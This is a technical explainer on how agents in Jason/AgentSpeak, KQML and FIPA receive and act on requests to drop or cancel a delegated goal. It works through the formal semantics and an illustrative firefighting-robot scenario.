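# Asking another agent to drop a goal: the unachieve message and the drop actions of Jason

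## How a belief-desire-intention agent holds a goal and receives a message

A multi-agent system consists of separate programs, called agents, that act on a shared environment and send each other messages. One agent can give another a goal and, in several agent programming languages, later send a message asking it to drop that goal. In Jason, the best-known of these languages, the later message is labelled `unachieve`. The receiver's own program determines whether the request is accepted, which current goals it affects, and what happens to work already under way. This is because of how such an agent stores its goals.

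Jason agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it is pursuing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning agents, to a logic by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, and to the many programming frameworks that turned the three notions into data structures. In 1996 Rao condensed an older planning system into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak, and Jason runs an extended version of it.

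### Plans, events and stacks

A Jason agent starts with some beliefs and a library of plans. A belief is a short logical statement such as `valve(south,v3)`, meaning that valve v3 is on the south side of a building. An achievement goal uses the same notation behind an exclamation mark, so `!douse(south)` stands for a state of affairs in which the fire on the south side is out. The agent does not work out from first principles how to get there. Automatic planning takes too much computing time for systems that must react quickly, as Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*. The programmer therefore writes recipes beforehand, and the interpreter chooses among them while the agent runs. A firefighting robot might have this one:

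```
+!douse(S) : valve(S,V)
   <- .send(r2, achieve, bring(hose,S));
      !reach(S);
      open(V);
      spray(S);
      close(V).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of a goal to douse some side S (capital letters mark variables). The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, a condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy before it can use the plan. This robot must believe that there is a valve on that side. The rest is the body, which can combine actions, belief updates, messages and further goals. Here the robot asks a second robot, r2, for a hose, takes on the subgoal of reaching the south side, opens the valve, sprays, and closes the valve.

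Plans respond to events, which record changes. The formal semantics writes an event as a pair ⟨te, i⟩, where te is the change and i is the intention it came from. If the change came from outside, i is empty. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) list three sources of these external events: perception, the agent's initial goals, and communication, which includes goals that other agents delegate.

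An intention is a stack of partly executed plans. The bottom plan handles the event that started the intention, and each plan above it pursues the subgoal at which the plan below has halted. Only the top plan runs. When the robot comes to `!reach(south)`, the interpreter posts the event `+!reach(south)`, stores the whole intention inside that event, and removes the intention from the set of those ready to run. The intention stays suspended until the interpreter finds a plan for `reach(south)` and pushes it on top. `!reach(south)` remains at the head of the lower plan's unfinished body until the upper plan succeeds.

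Subgoals can suspend an intention, but an intention is also suspended while it waits for feedback from the environment on a physical action or for another agent's answer to a question. When a stop request arrives, the intention it concerns may be suspended for any of these reasons, so searching only the runnable intentions would miss much of what the agent is doing.

### One reasoning cycle

Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, divide the AgentSpeak control loop into three phases: sense, deliberate and act. Implementations vary a good deal, they note, around the same core. Vieira and colleagues cut the loop more finely, and in their version a single cycle goes like this:

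1. The agent takes one message from its inbox. If the message passes the acceptance function, a test that the agent's designer supplies, the interpreter carries out its effect, such as adding a belief or posting a goal event. Otherwise the interpreter discards it.
2. The agent takes one event from the set of waiting events.
3. The interpreter collects the plans whose trigger fits the event, keeps those whose context holds, and chooses one. For an external event the chosen plan starts a new stack. For a subgoal it goes on top of the stack that raised the subgoal.
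4. The agent picks one intention, and the interpreter runs the next formula in the body of its top plan. Finished plans then come off the stack.

The programmer can rewrite the selection function that makes each choice in this list (message, event, plan, intention). If the message function takes messages in order of arrival, a stop request with nine messages ahead of it waits nine cycles, and the robot may run a step of its plan in each of them. Vieira and colleagues describe the function as expressing the priority the programmer gives each type of message, so a programmer could move stop requests to the front, although the cycle does not do this automatically.

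A programmer can also make the wait longer by labelling a plan `atomic`. Once such a plan has begun, the interpreter runs no other intention until it finishes, according to *Jason*, the manual for an early release (Bordini and Hübner, 2007). As the cycle is specified, the agent would still read its messages in the meantime, but if carrying out the stop request needs a plan of its own, that plan cannot run until the atomic plan finishes. Physical actions raise a separate difficulty. The interpreter hands them to the robot's hardware and continues its cycle, so a robot that has begun to drive keeps driving while the interpreter reads the stop request.

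### When an agent has a goal

An agent can only drop a goal that it has, so "having" needs an exact sense. In general nobody can say when an arbitrary piece of software intends something. For AgentSpeak one can, because the answer is a matter of looking through known data structures. Bordini and Hübner (2010), in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, set out the definitions. They write C for the agent's current circumstance, which has three parts: C_I, the intentions ready to run; C_E, the waiting events; and C_A, the actions under way. Events and actions may each have a suspended intention attached. A helper function, agls, lists the achievement goals in a stack by reading the trigger of every plan in it:

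```
agls(empty stack)       = {}
agls(i with p on top)   = {g} ∪ agls(i)   if the trigger of p is +!g
                        = agls(i)         otherwise

Int(g)  ≡  g ∈ agls(i) for some i in C_I
           or for some ⟨te, i⟩ in C_E
           or for some ⟨a, i⟩ in C_A

Des(g)  ≡  ⟨+!g, i⟩ ∈ C_E for some i,  or  Int(g)
```

The agent intends g if it has chosen a plan for g and that plan is in a stack, whether the stack is ready to run, waiting inside an event or waiting on an action. The agent desires g if it intends g, or if a new goal event for g is still waiting for a plan. An order to douse the south side is therefore only a desire when it first arrives, and also becomes an intention when the interpreter chooses a plan. Jason's two drop actions, `.drop_desire` and `.drop_intention`, take their names from this distinction.

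The definitions apply to goals by name, regardless of which stack a goal is in or why it is there. If two unrelated stacks both contain a plan for `reach(south)`, the agent simply intends `reach(south)`. A goal written further down a plan's body does not count until execution gets to it.

AgentSpeak lets a programmer trigger a plan on a change of belief, such as `+smoke(south)`, with a body that opens the valve directly. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues criticise this practice because the purpose then exists only in the designer's mind, and the running intention has no explicit goal. They want plans to have goals so that code is modular and reusable. The missing goal also makes the intention harder to stop, because agls returns nothing for its stack and a request that names a goal cannot match it.

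The 2010 semantics covers failure and the drop actions but not communication, and it lists joining the two as future work. The communication semantics keeps an intention that is waiting for another agent's reply in a separate set, which the 2010 definition does not search. The current interpreter searches more places. Its test for an intention includes intentions in the event list, intentions with pending actions and intentions "waiting for something", according to the reference page, Jason's *Class intend*. Jason's *Class desire* keeps the older meaning of a desire, which is a waiting goal event or a goal in some intention. The release notes, Jason (2024), record a 2020 revision of the goal states that both tests use; the latest version they list is 3.3, from February 2024.

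### Performatives, sending and sources

Agent communication is modelled on speech-act theory. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated an utterance as an action by which a speaker tries to change something, usually the hearer's state of mind. In ordinary talk the hearer has to work out what kind of act an utterance is, but a software message states it in a label called the performative. The sender uses `tell` to influence the receiver's beliefs and `achieve` to influence its goals. Vieira and colleagues define `unachieve` as a request for the receiver "to drop the intention of achieving" the state of affairs in the message. Agents use other performatives to ask questions and to pass plans to one another.

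Speech-act theory also distinguishes the kind of act from its effect, which is beyond the speaker's control. Vieira and colleagues add that a command, unlike a request, requires the hearer to be subordinate to the speaker. The label `achieve` fits both, so if rank is to matter, the receiver's program has to account for it.

To send a message, an agent runs the built-in action `.send(receiver, performative, content)` in the body of a plan. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool describe the received message as a triple of sender, performative and content, to which the formal semantics adds an identifier. The infrastructure moves the message asynchronously from the sender's outbox to the receiver's inbox. If the message is a question, the sender's intention waits for the answer. After `achieve` or `unachieve`, the intention continues without waiting, so the sender of an `unachieve`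 message gets no confirmation that the message arrived or that the receiver dropped the goal.

When a commander runs `.send(r1, achieve, douse(south))`, the robot r1 gets the goal `douse(south)[source(commander)]`. The part in brackets is a source annotation, which records where an item came from. The guide to performatives in Jason's documentation gives the same form for any goal that arrives by `achieve`. For beliefs, the source may also be `percept`, if the agent perceived the fact itself, or `self`, if it made a note while carrying out a plan. The formal semantics records the sender's name when a `tell` message adds a belief but, unlike the interpreter, does not record it when an `achieve` message adds a goal.

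Annotations change what counts as a match. A pattern fits a stored item, according to the guide to annotations in Jason's documentation, if the underlying terms fit and the pattern's annotations are a subset of the item's. Applied to the commander's order, the rule works out as follows:

| Pattern | Goal the agent has | Match |
|---|---|---|
| `douse(south)` | `douse(south)[source(commander)]` | yes |
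| `douse(south)[source(commander)]` | `douse(south)[source(commander)]` | yes |
| `douse(south)[source(r2)]` | `douse(south)[source(commander)]` | no |
| `douse(south)[source(commander)]` | `douse(south)` | no |

A pattern without annotations matches a goal from any source, because the empty set is a subset of every set. This default is sensible for evidence. A plan whose context requires a belief from two named sources will not run if only one has supplied it, while a plan whose context names no source can run on a belief from anyone. When an agent is asked to drop a goal, the same default means that the pattern with the fewest annotations matches the most goals.

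### A fire on the south side

Vieira and colleagues illustrate their rules with a team of firefighting robots. One watches from a helicopter and reports that the fire is spreading south. The ground commander then sends a third robot an `achieve` message to take up a position there. The illustrative example below extends their scene and is far simpler than a working robot's program.

The commander sends r1 the goal `douse(south)`. The robot takes up the plan shown earlier, asks r2 for a hose and sets off. It also has a patrol goal of its own, which it took up before the fire:

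```
+!patrol <- !reach(north); !reach(south); !patrol.
+!reach(S) <- drive(S).
```

The patrol had finished with the north side and was due to go south when the order came. The robot's hardware serves one task at a time, and it holds back the patrol's drive command until the firefighting is over. Two moments in the story matter, one while r1 is on its way and one after it has opened the valve:

```
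ON THE WAY
Stack 1  top     +!reach(south)[source(self)]
                 still to do: drive(south)
         bottom  +!douse(south)[source(commander)]
                 still to do: !reach(south); open(v3);
                              spray(south); close(v3)

Stack 2  top     +!reach(south)[source(self)]
                 still to do: drive(south)
         bottom  +!patrol[source(self)]
                 still to do: !reach(south); !patrol

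VALVE OPEN
Stack 1  only    +!douse(south)[source(commander)]
                 still to do: spray(south); close(v3)

Stack 2  as before
```

The layout roughly follows the description returned by the built-in action in Jason's *Class intention*, which gives a trigger and a plan body for each plan in a stack. At both moments, each stack is waiting on an action, either driving or spraying, and the set of runnable intentions is empty. The third clause in the definition of intending covers this case, since without it a robot fighting a fire would count as intending nothing. The interpreter can also report why work on a goal has paused. For `reach(south)`, the test in Jason's *Class suspended* would give the reason `act`, which means that an action is awaiting feedback.

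The commander's name appears only on the goal at the bottom of stack 1. Both instances of `reach(south)` have the source `self` because r1's own plans created them, even though one of them exists only to serve the commander's order. The bottom goal on the second robot's stack is `bring(hose,south)[source(r1)]`, and nothing on that stack mentions the commander. The semantics of Vieira and colleagues leaves out nested annotations, which could record that r1 was passing on somebody else's wish.

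Now the commander wants r1 to stop. Anyone designing a language or protocol that supports such a request has to answer the same five questions, and the answers differ a good deal between designs.

- Does the receiver accept the request? The commander gave the order and presumably may withdraw it. It is less obvious what r1 should do with the same message from r2, or with a request from the commander to abandon the patrol.
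- What does the request match? `douse(south)` picks out one goal. `reach(south)` picks out two while r1 is on its way, and after the valve is open it picks out only the patrol's.
- What does the receiver remove? It could take away a single plan, everything above that plan, or the entire stack. The hose request is in another agent's memory, where r1 cannot delete it.
- Who cleans up? The step that closes the valve is the last line of the plan that r1 would be abandoning. If the plan goes while the water is running, that line goes with it.
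- Does the sender hear what happened? An ordinary `achieve` message brings no acknowledgement. Vieira and colleagues show how to program one, with a plan by which the receiver reports first that it has agreed to the task and later that it has finished, and a belief by which the sender remembers having delegated it. Their example has no message for a task that the receiver drops halfway.

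## Withdrawing a request in the KQML and FIPA message standards

A commander that tells r1 to leave the fire could mean several things. It may only be withdrawing its wish that r1 put the fire out, leaving r1 to decide whether to carry on. It may want r1 to stop pursuing the goal, whatever state the valve and the hose are in. Or it may want r1 to reverse what it has done, close the valve and go back to where it was. Each of these can happen without the next, since r1 can learn that the commander has lost interest and keep spraying, or stop fighting the fire and leave the water running.

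In Jason, `unachieve` asks the receiver to stop pursuing a goal. The word comes from the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), where it first meant withdrawing a wish and later meant reversing an effect. KQML grew out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, whose members wanted planners, databases and design tools written in different programming languages to exchange knowledge while running. Each KQML agent appears to other agents as a "virtual knowledge base" of beliefs and goals, however it is implemented.

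### A stop message and a denial

An early proposal for KQML, Shapiro and Chalupsky's *KQML* (1992), included a control message that could suspend, continue or stop work on an earlier request. A program that received "stop" was to end the work at the next possible point. If it had already finished, the message had no effect. The sender identified the request by its ID, much as in *Cancellation* (2025), part of the Model Context Protocol, a current standard for connecting language models to tools. The work was answering queries, so stopping it had few lasting effects. In the simple protocol their prototype used, the client waited for the server's final reply before sending anything else, so it could not interrupt a running search.

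The draft specification of the following year has a message for abandoning a series of answers, but none for stopping work on a goal. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993), in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*, define `unachieve` in a single line, as the same as a `deny` of an `achieve`. Its meaning follows from the definitions of those two, with S as the sender and R as the receiver:

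```
achieve(X)     S wants R to want to make X true
deny(M)        the meaning of message M is not true of S
unachieve(X)   it is not true that S wants R to want to make X true
```

The "not" applies to the wish, so the sender reports only that it lacks one. This is weaker than wishing that R would give up X, and weaker still than wishing X to be false. Finin and colleagues likewise note that an agent that sends `untell`, the denial of a `tell`, denies holding a statement but does not assert its opposite.

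If the commander sends r1 this `unachieve` for `douse(south)`, r1 learns something about the commander, but nothing follows about r1's own goals. Finin and colleagues deliberately define each message by what must be true of its sender, because autonomous agents may have conflicting agendas and the receiver should be able to choose an action that fits its other functions. A cooperative robot would probably drop the goal, but one whose patrol route runs past the fire might reasonably continue, whether it has already opened the valve or is still on its way to the fire.

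The commander would not necessarily learn which of these r1 had chosen, because in the 1993 draft a sender that expects a reply attaches a `:reply-with` parameter, and the definition of `unachieve` does not include one. A sender can also give up its freedom to withdraw a goal by setting the `:force` parameter of an `achieve` message to `permanent`, which guarantees that it will never deny the message's meaning. The parameter is meant to save receivers from tracking statements that might later change, but a goal sent with the value `permanent` amounts to an irrevocable order. The default is `tentative`, so an ordinary order to douse the south side can still be withdrawn.

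### Setting a motor back

*A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) changed the meaning of `unachieve` to a request to reverse an earlier `achieve`. An agent may send it only after a corresponding `achieve`. In the paper's example, agent A wants a certain torque from a motor that agent B controls. B has already advertised, in a message labelled id1, that it will process such requests.

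| Performative | Sender | In reply to | Own label | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `achieve` | A | id1 | id2 | `torque(motor1,5)` |
| `tell` (optional) | B | id2 | id3 | `torque(motor1,5)` |
| `unachieve` | A | id1 | id4 | `torque(motor1,5)` |
| `untell` (optional) | B | id4 | id5 | `torque(motor1,5)` |

With the first message, A asks B to set the torque to 5. B does so, unless the motor was at 5 already, and may confirm the new value with a `tell`. Some time later A sends `unachieve` with the same content. Labrou and Finin explain this as, in effect, a request to bring back the previous setting, which A does not know. If the motor had been at 3, B returns it to 3. B may then acknowledge with an `untell`, which means that `torque(motor1,5)` is no longer in its knowledge base. (The explanatory text attributes this last message to A, but the message itself names B as the sender.)

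A learns little from this acknowledgement, because the same `untell` would be accurate if B had set the motor to 9 by mistake. If B instead sends a `tell` with the restored value, A learns what the setting was before A intervened.

A could not have sent a second `achieve` instead, because it did not know what number to ask for. Labrou and Finin give a more general reason where they introduce `uninsert`, the message for taking back an addition to another agent's knowledge base. Messages of this family are meant to reverse an earlier action rather than negate its effects. Any torque other than 5 would negate the effect of A's order, but only a torque of 3 would reverse it. B therefore has to record the old value when it carries out the `achieve`, before it knows whether anyone will want that value restored. The proposal has no rule on how long B must keep the record.

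It is also unclear which order B should reverse if there have been several. In the table, the `unachieve` refers to id1, the label of B's advertisement, and not to id2, the label of the `achieve`, so B has to find the corresponding `achieve` from the content. Suppose A sets the torque to 5, then to 7, and then sends `unachieve` for 5. B could leave the motor at 7, since the first order no longer has any effect, or go back to 3, which would undo both orders. The same problem would arise if a second client had changed the setting in the meantime.

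Labrou and Finin have a separate message, `discard`, for an agent that has merely lost interest, but only where its earlier request was for information. An agent that has subscribed to updates from another sends `discard` when it wants no more answers. Labrou and Finin see no need for an `unsubscribe`, because a subscription changes nothing in the other agent's knowledge base and leaves nothing to undo. The 1997 proposal has no equivalent for achievement goals, so a commander that wanted r1 to stop working, but not to reverse its work, would have no message to send.

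### When there is nothing to put back

Reversal suits the motor because setting a torque is quick, results in a single number and works equally well in both directions. Putting out a fire differs in these respects.

The commander might send `unachieve` while r1 is still driving to the fire. The 1997 rule requires a corresponding `achieve`, but not that the `achieve` succeeded. Labrou and Finin are more explicit about deletions. They say that `undelete` restores whatever the receiver deleted, assuming that the original deletion succeeded. If the same assumption applies to `unachieve`, the message has no effect while r1 is on its way, because r1 has not yet put out the fire and there is no result to reverse. The commander could call r1 off only after the fire was out. It seems more natural to read the message as asking r1 to abandon the attempt and undo its preparations, by driving back and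 telling r2 to keep the hose. That reading adds to the definition, because abandoning a goal is different from reversing its result.

When the valve is open, reversal has one advantage over simply stopping. The valve was closed before the order came, so restoring the earlier state includes closing it, which partly settles the clean-up question. But the robot cannot return the water to the pipe, and if the fire is already out, literally reversing `douse(south)` would mean that r1 lights it again. No commander would want that, but to rule it out, r1 would have to judge which effects the commander wants undone, and the message has no parameter for this. Even for effects that r1 could undo, finding a series of actions that leads back to the starting point would require the automatic planning that BDI agents do without.

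r1 can answer `sorry`, which means that it understood the message but did not process it to the end. In Labrou and Finin's example, an agent answers an `insert` with `sorry` and so never adds the sentence. The commander could conclude from this reply that r1 had not carried out the reversal, but not whether r1 was still fighting the fire. The 1993 version of `sorry` had an optional comment in which the receiver could explain itself, but the 1997 version has none.

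### Preconditions and postconditions

A formal semantics might settle some of what the English definitions leave open. In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin describe a performative by the conditions that must hold for the sender and receiver beforehand, the conditions that hold for each afterwards, and a completion condition that holds once the exchange has served its purpose. They write these conditions with operators for belief, knowledge, wanting and intending. The paper covers `advertise`, `ask-if`, `tell`, `sorry` and `broker-one`, but gives no preconditions or postconditions for `unachieve`. Their earlier paper, *A semantics approach for KQML*, covers eight performatives, and `unachieve` is not among them. The semantics for the whole set is in Labrou's 1996 doctoral thesis, *Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*.

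Two of the published definitions still bear on withdrawal. The first is `advertise`:

```
advertise(B, A, M)
  before, for B:   Int(B, Proc(B, M))
  after,  for A:   Know(A, Int(B, Proc(B, M)))
```

When agent B advertises message M to agent A, B intends to process M if A sends it, and A then knows this. But processing (`Proc`) means only that B passes the message to the code that handles it. Labrou and Finin add that this does not guarantee that the code processes the message properly or conforms to the semantics. A therefore has no formal assurance about what happens after B passes the request to that code.

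The other is `sorry`, which blocks the postconditions of the message it answers. The postconditions count as established unless the receiver replies with `sorry` or `error`. Acknowledging an `unachieve` is optional, so a commander that receives no reply may assume that r1 complied. But a robot whose program had crashed with the valve open would also send no reply. KQML assumes that messages arrive reliably, but both specifications warn that reliable delivery is less useful than it seems unless the agents are reliable too.

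Logicians had not given much attention to the receiver's side either. In a 2005 paper, Levesque and his co-authors wrote that there had been much discussion of how agents change their beliefs but little of how they change their goals. The earlier models they extended covered adopting a goal but not dropping one.

### FIPA's cancel

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, published a competing set of standards. Its library of message types has no `unachieve`. The message for withdrawal is `cancel`, by which, in the definition of FIPA (2002) in the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, one agent informs another that it no longer intends the other to perform some action. The formal model, for a sender i, a receiver j and an action a, reads:

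```
<i, cancel(j, a)>  ≡  <i, disconfirm(j, I_i Done(a))>

  FP:  ¬I_i Done(a)  ∧  B_i (B_j I_i Done(a)  ∨  U_j I_i Done(a))
  RE:  B_j ¬I_i Done(a)
```

`I_i Done(a)` means that i intends a to be done. `B` stands for belief, and `U` for uncertain belief, where the agent thinks something is more likely true than false. The feasibility precondition, FP, must hold before i may send the message. It requires that i does not have the intention, and that i believes j either believes i has it or thinks this likely. The rational effect, RE, which i can hope to bring about, is that j believes i does not have the intention.

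In the fire example, the action a is r1's dousing of the south side. If everything goes as modelled, r1 ends up with a correct belief about the commander, but the model includes no change to r1's goals or actions. This is close to the 1993 `unachieve`, except that `cancel` presupposes that the receiver still believes the sender has the intention, and FIPA adds that the sender should believe the action is under way or planned. `cancel` therefore fits both moments in the example, and in both cases r1 can note the message and carry on.

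FIPA rules out the stronger readings explicitly. Sending `cancel` is not the same as telling j that i intends it to stop, or that i intends it not to perform the action at all. Side by side, in the same notation:

```
¬I_i Done(a)            i has no intention that j do a
I_i ¬Done(a)            i intends that j not do a
I_i Done(stop(j, a))    i intends that j stop doing a
```

Only the first line is a `cancel`. An agent that wants the third must send a separate request to stop. FIPA notes that the semantics do not guarantee that j will stop, because j "is free to ignore" the request. The commander would need to send two messages, one to take back its order and one to ask r1 to stop, and r1 would not have to comply with either.

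The sender's obligation also became weaker. In an earlier version, FIPA (2000) wrote that an agent that drops its intention "has to inform" the other agent, but in the 2002 text it "can" do so. The later wording therefore allows a commander to drop its intention without telling r1, which then keeps working on a result the commander no longer wants.

The specification is not wholly consistent with its own formal model. FIPA recommends `cancel` for ending a subscription or any other standing request, but concedes in a footnote that the model might not properly capture this use. In the worked example, an agent has asked another to report the price of a widget whenever it goes above 50, and later sends `cancel`. The accompanying text describes this message as asking the receiver to cancel the standing request. The sender presumably wants the reports to stop, not just for the receiver to update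 its beliefs.

### The cancel exchange

FIPA also standardised whole conversations, which it calls interaction protocols. In the request protocol, an initiator asks a participant to perform an action, and the participant refuses or agrees. If it agrees, it must eventually report that the action failed, that it is done, or what the result was. All the messages carry the same conversation identifier.

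At any point the initiator may break in with a second, smaller protocol for cancelling, which FIPA (2002) added in a revision of the *Request Interaction Protocol Specification*. It works like this:

1. The initiator sends `cancel` with the conversation identifier of the exchange that it wants to end.
2. The participant replies with `inform-done` if the interaction is over, or with `failure` if the cancellation did not succeed.

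Either agent can also reply `not-understood` to any message in the protocol. This reply may end the whole interaction and void any commitments made in it, so a robot that cannot interpret a `cancel` might end the conversation by replying `not-understood`.

In this setting `cancel` has a stronger meaning than in the library. FIPA explains it "roughly" as a sign that the initiator is no longer interested in the interaction and that the interaction should end in a manner acceptable to both sides. Calling for the interaction to end goes beyond reporting the initiator's intentions. Because the ending should be acceptable to both sides, r1 could treat an immediate halt as unacceptable while the valve is open, close the valve first and then reply `inform-done`. But the protocol does not require this, and the commander cannot tell from the reply whether r1 closed the valve.

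The reply can also be ambiguous in its meaning. Suppose r1 puts the fire out while the commander's `cancel` is on its way. In the same conversation, r1 would use `inform-done` to report either success under the request protocol or a successful cancellation under the cancel protocol. To know whether the fire is out or r1 has given up, the commander has to look at the message's content or at a label that ties it to a particular earlier message. The cancel protocol also lacks the `refuse` message that a participant can send in response to the original request. A robot that decides to finish the job can only send `failure`, which it would also send if it tried to stop and something went wrong.

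The exchange about the hose is a separate conversation, in which r1 is the initiator and r2 the participant. Ending the commander's conversation with r1 does not end it, so r1 would have to send its own `cancel` to r2. FIPA lists nested protocols, asynchrony, unexpected termination and "the effects of cancelling actions" among the matters that the specification does not address, and these are what make r1 difficult to stop.

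### Meanings that nobody can check

An agent that implements a FIPA message type must follow that type's formal definition. To check whether the commander used `cancel` correctly, someone would have to establish that the commander had no intention that r1 douse the fire, and that it believed r1 thought otherwise. If the commander were a Jason program, they could look up its intentions. But it could also be a short C program that sends `cancel` whenever a temperature reading falls below a threshold, and in that program it is unclear whether anything counts as an intention.

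Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, makes this a general objection to what he calls mentalistic semantics. He argues that communication is public and mental states are private, so a definition in terms of mental states leaves out something that clearly happens when agents exchange messages. In practice, nobody can verify an agent's beliefs and intentions without access to its internal construction. Singh adds that even with that access, the theories of the time would not pick out a unique set of beliefs and intentions. The problem matters most in open systems, where the agents come from different companies and serve different interests. Nearly twenty years later, Singh's lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2018), still described compliance as "impossible under mentalism".

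Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote the AgentSpeak communication semantics, described the problem as one of verification in papers of 1998 and 2000. A standard is useful only if people can determine whether a given program conforms to it. When the standard consists of formulas about belief and intention, this requires a systematic way to work out from the program's states whether the formulas are true, and no such method exists for arbitrary software.

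The preconditions can also be awkward to follow. Singh complains in his slides that a FIPA agent may inform another of something only if it believes that the other does not already know it. The precondition of `cancel` has a similar consequence. A commander that has sent one `cancel` and is unsure whether it arrived no longer believes that r1 still thinks the commander has the intention, so strictly speaking it is not allowed to resend the message to be safe.

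Labrou and Finin accept much of the criticism. In their position paper *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language*, they write that under semantics like FIPA's a designer can simply declare compliance, since there is no way to test the code against the formal description. In response, they treat talk of wanting and intending as only a way of viewing an agent, independent of any particular theory of what these states are, and they treat the preconditions and postconditions as guidance for the programmer who writes the message-handling code. This makes the semantics easier to use but not testable, as their own caveat about `Proc` shows.

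An outsider can check the order of messages without knowing anything about the agents' internal workings. A monitor could use the rules for permissible conversations to watch an agent's traffic and let through only valid sequences. It could enforce the 1997 rule that an `unachieve` must follow a corresponding `achieve`. Singh answers such proposals by saying that a rule about order is devoid of content. One could replace `unachieve` with any other token and the monitor would work just as well, whether the receiver took the token to mean "reverse", "stop" or "I have lost interest".

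His own alternative is to define messages by social commitments. A commitment has a debtor, who owes something, a creditor, to whom the debtor owes it, and a group within which it holds. Agents can create and cancel commitments, subject to further commitments that act as the rules of the group. The model is the auction room, where a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder privately intended. In a simplified form that leaves out the group, a request aims at the first of these commitments and a prohibition at the second:

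```
request(x, y, p)    C(y, x, p will come true)
forbid(x, y, p)     C(y, x, p will not come true)
```

Requests and prohibitions also differ in timing. A sender who makes a request vouches only that the receiver will eventually take on the commitment, whereas one who forbids something vouches that the prohibition binds the receiver at once, which is closer to what a commander needs when a stop is urgent.

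In the fire example, this separates two acts that `cancel` tends to blur. The commander can release r1 from its commitment to douse the south side, after which r1 owes the commander nothing and may continue if it likes. Or the commander can forbid r1 to go on, which creates a new commitment that r1 breaks if it keeps spraying. The content of the ban needs care, because forbidding the fire to go out is a much stranger order than forbidding r1 to use the hose. In either case, an observer who has a record of the messages and can see the valve can judge whether r1 did what it owed, but not whether it has dropped the goal or merely paused. Singh also acknowledges that an agent may break any commitment.

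The AgentSpeak semantics avoids the objection by covering only AgentSpeak agents rather than arbitrary software. Vieira and colleagues call their account "computationally grounded", and its rule for `unachieve` can refer directly to the stacks that the receiver has to remove. Checking that r1 followed the rule still requires inspecting r1's memory, which its own programmer can do but a commander from another organisation usually cannot.

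## The unachieve rule in the formal semantics of AgentSpeak

The formal rule that Vieira and colleagues wrote for `unachieve` does not mention the stacks that a stop request concerns, although it could. It turns an accepted request into an event, and what happens next depends on the receiver's plans. A robot asked to stop fighting the fire can therefore process the message exactly as specified and keep fighting it.

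### Two rules that differ in one sign

The semantics is operational, which means that it describes a running agent as a configuration and gives rules for moving from one configuration to the next. A configuration ⟨ag, C, M, T, s⟩ consists of the agent's beliefs and plans (ag), its circumstance (C, with the intentions C_I, the events C_E and the actions C_A), its messages (M, with an inbox M_In and an outbox M_Out), notes for the current cycle (T) and the step that the cycle has reached (s). Written out as conditions and changes, with ⊤ standing for the empty intention, the rules for the two messages are:

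```
Achieve
   when   S_M(M_In) = ⟨mid, id, Achieve, at⟩
   and    SocAcc(id, Achieve, at) is true
   then   M_In loses the message
          C_E gains the event ⟨+!at, ⊤⟩
          s goes from ProcMsg to SelEv

Unachieve
   when   S_M(M_In) = ⟨mid, id, Unachieve, at⟩
   and    SocAcc(id, Unachieve, at) is true
   then   M_In loses the message
          C_E gains the event ⟨-!at, ⊤⟩
          s goes from ProcMsg to SelEv
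```

The rule applies only if the message-selection function S_M has picked this message from the inbox and the acceptance function SocAcc returns true for its sender, performative and content. Here mid is the message's identifier, id is its sender and at is its content, such as `douse(south)`. The rule then removes the message from the inbox, adds a new event to the waiting ones, and moves the agent from the message-processing step to the event-selection step.

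The rule changes nothing else, so the agent keeps its beliefs, its plans, and every intention and action under way. The new event contains the empty intention, so nothing connects it to the stack in which r1 is pursuing `douse(south)`. The sender's name and the identifier are lost with the message, so the trigger of a plan that responds to the event doesn't identify who wants r1 to stop or which order they are withdrawing. The rule also doesn't require r1 to have the goal, so an `unachieve` for a fire that r1 knows nothing about produces the same kind of event.

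Under the 2010 definitions of desiring and intending, r1 desires the goal as soon as it accepts the `achieve`, because the event `+!douse(south)` is then waiting. Accepting the `unachieve`, however, does not itself change what r1 desires or intends. In *Speech-Act Based Communication*, a retrospective on this work, Moreira, Vieira and Bordini (2012) write that the events "might have effects" on the receiver's intentions once the agent handles them. Their first version of the semantics, from 2003, already included `unachieve`.

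The interpreter withdraws a belief or a plan itself, whereas withdrawing a goal requires the receiver to have a plan for doing so. If r1 accepts an `untell`, the interpreter removes the sender from the belief's sources, deletes the belief if it had no other source, and also posts an event. If r1 accepts an `untell-how`, which asks an agent to disregard a plan, the interpreter deletes the plan from r1's library.

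Vieira and colleagues assume that an agent with a plan for `-!g` will use it to handle all aspects of dropping the intention. The plan would have to alter the set of intentions, and they state that the mechanisms for doing so had "not been included in any formalisation of AgentSpeak as yet", although Jason already had them. In their grammar, a plan body can contain actions, goals and belief updates, but no formula that removes a goal. Bordini and Hübner supplied formal drop rules three years later.

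### An event with two uses

Programmers were already using `-!g` events for a different purpose, to handle plan failure. Vieira and colleagues mention this use in a footnote but leave it out of their semantics. Rao's original syntax allowed such events, but he did not discuss their meaning, and Bordini and Hübner concede that he may have had a completely different one in mind.

Anyone who writes a plan for `-!douse(S)` is therefore writing it for two occasions, one where r1 has failed to put the fire out and one where somebody has asked it to stop. If the plan responds to failure by trying again, a stop request will start r1 on the fire a second time. The triggers are identical, and the events differ only in their second part:

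```
a plan for g has failed       ⟨-!g, i⟩    i is the stack in which it failed
r1 accepted an unachieve      ⟨-!g, ⊤⟩    no stack
```

If the programmer has written no plan for `-!g`, the interpreter discards the event along with any intention inside it. After a failure, this removes the whole stack and ends the goal. Bordini and Hübner intend this, since a programmer leaves out the plan to indicate that the agent should not try again. After a stop request, the event contains no stack, so r1 keeps the goal that the commander wants it to give up.

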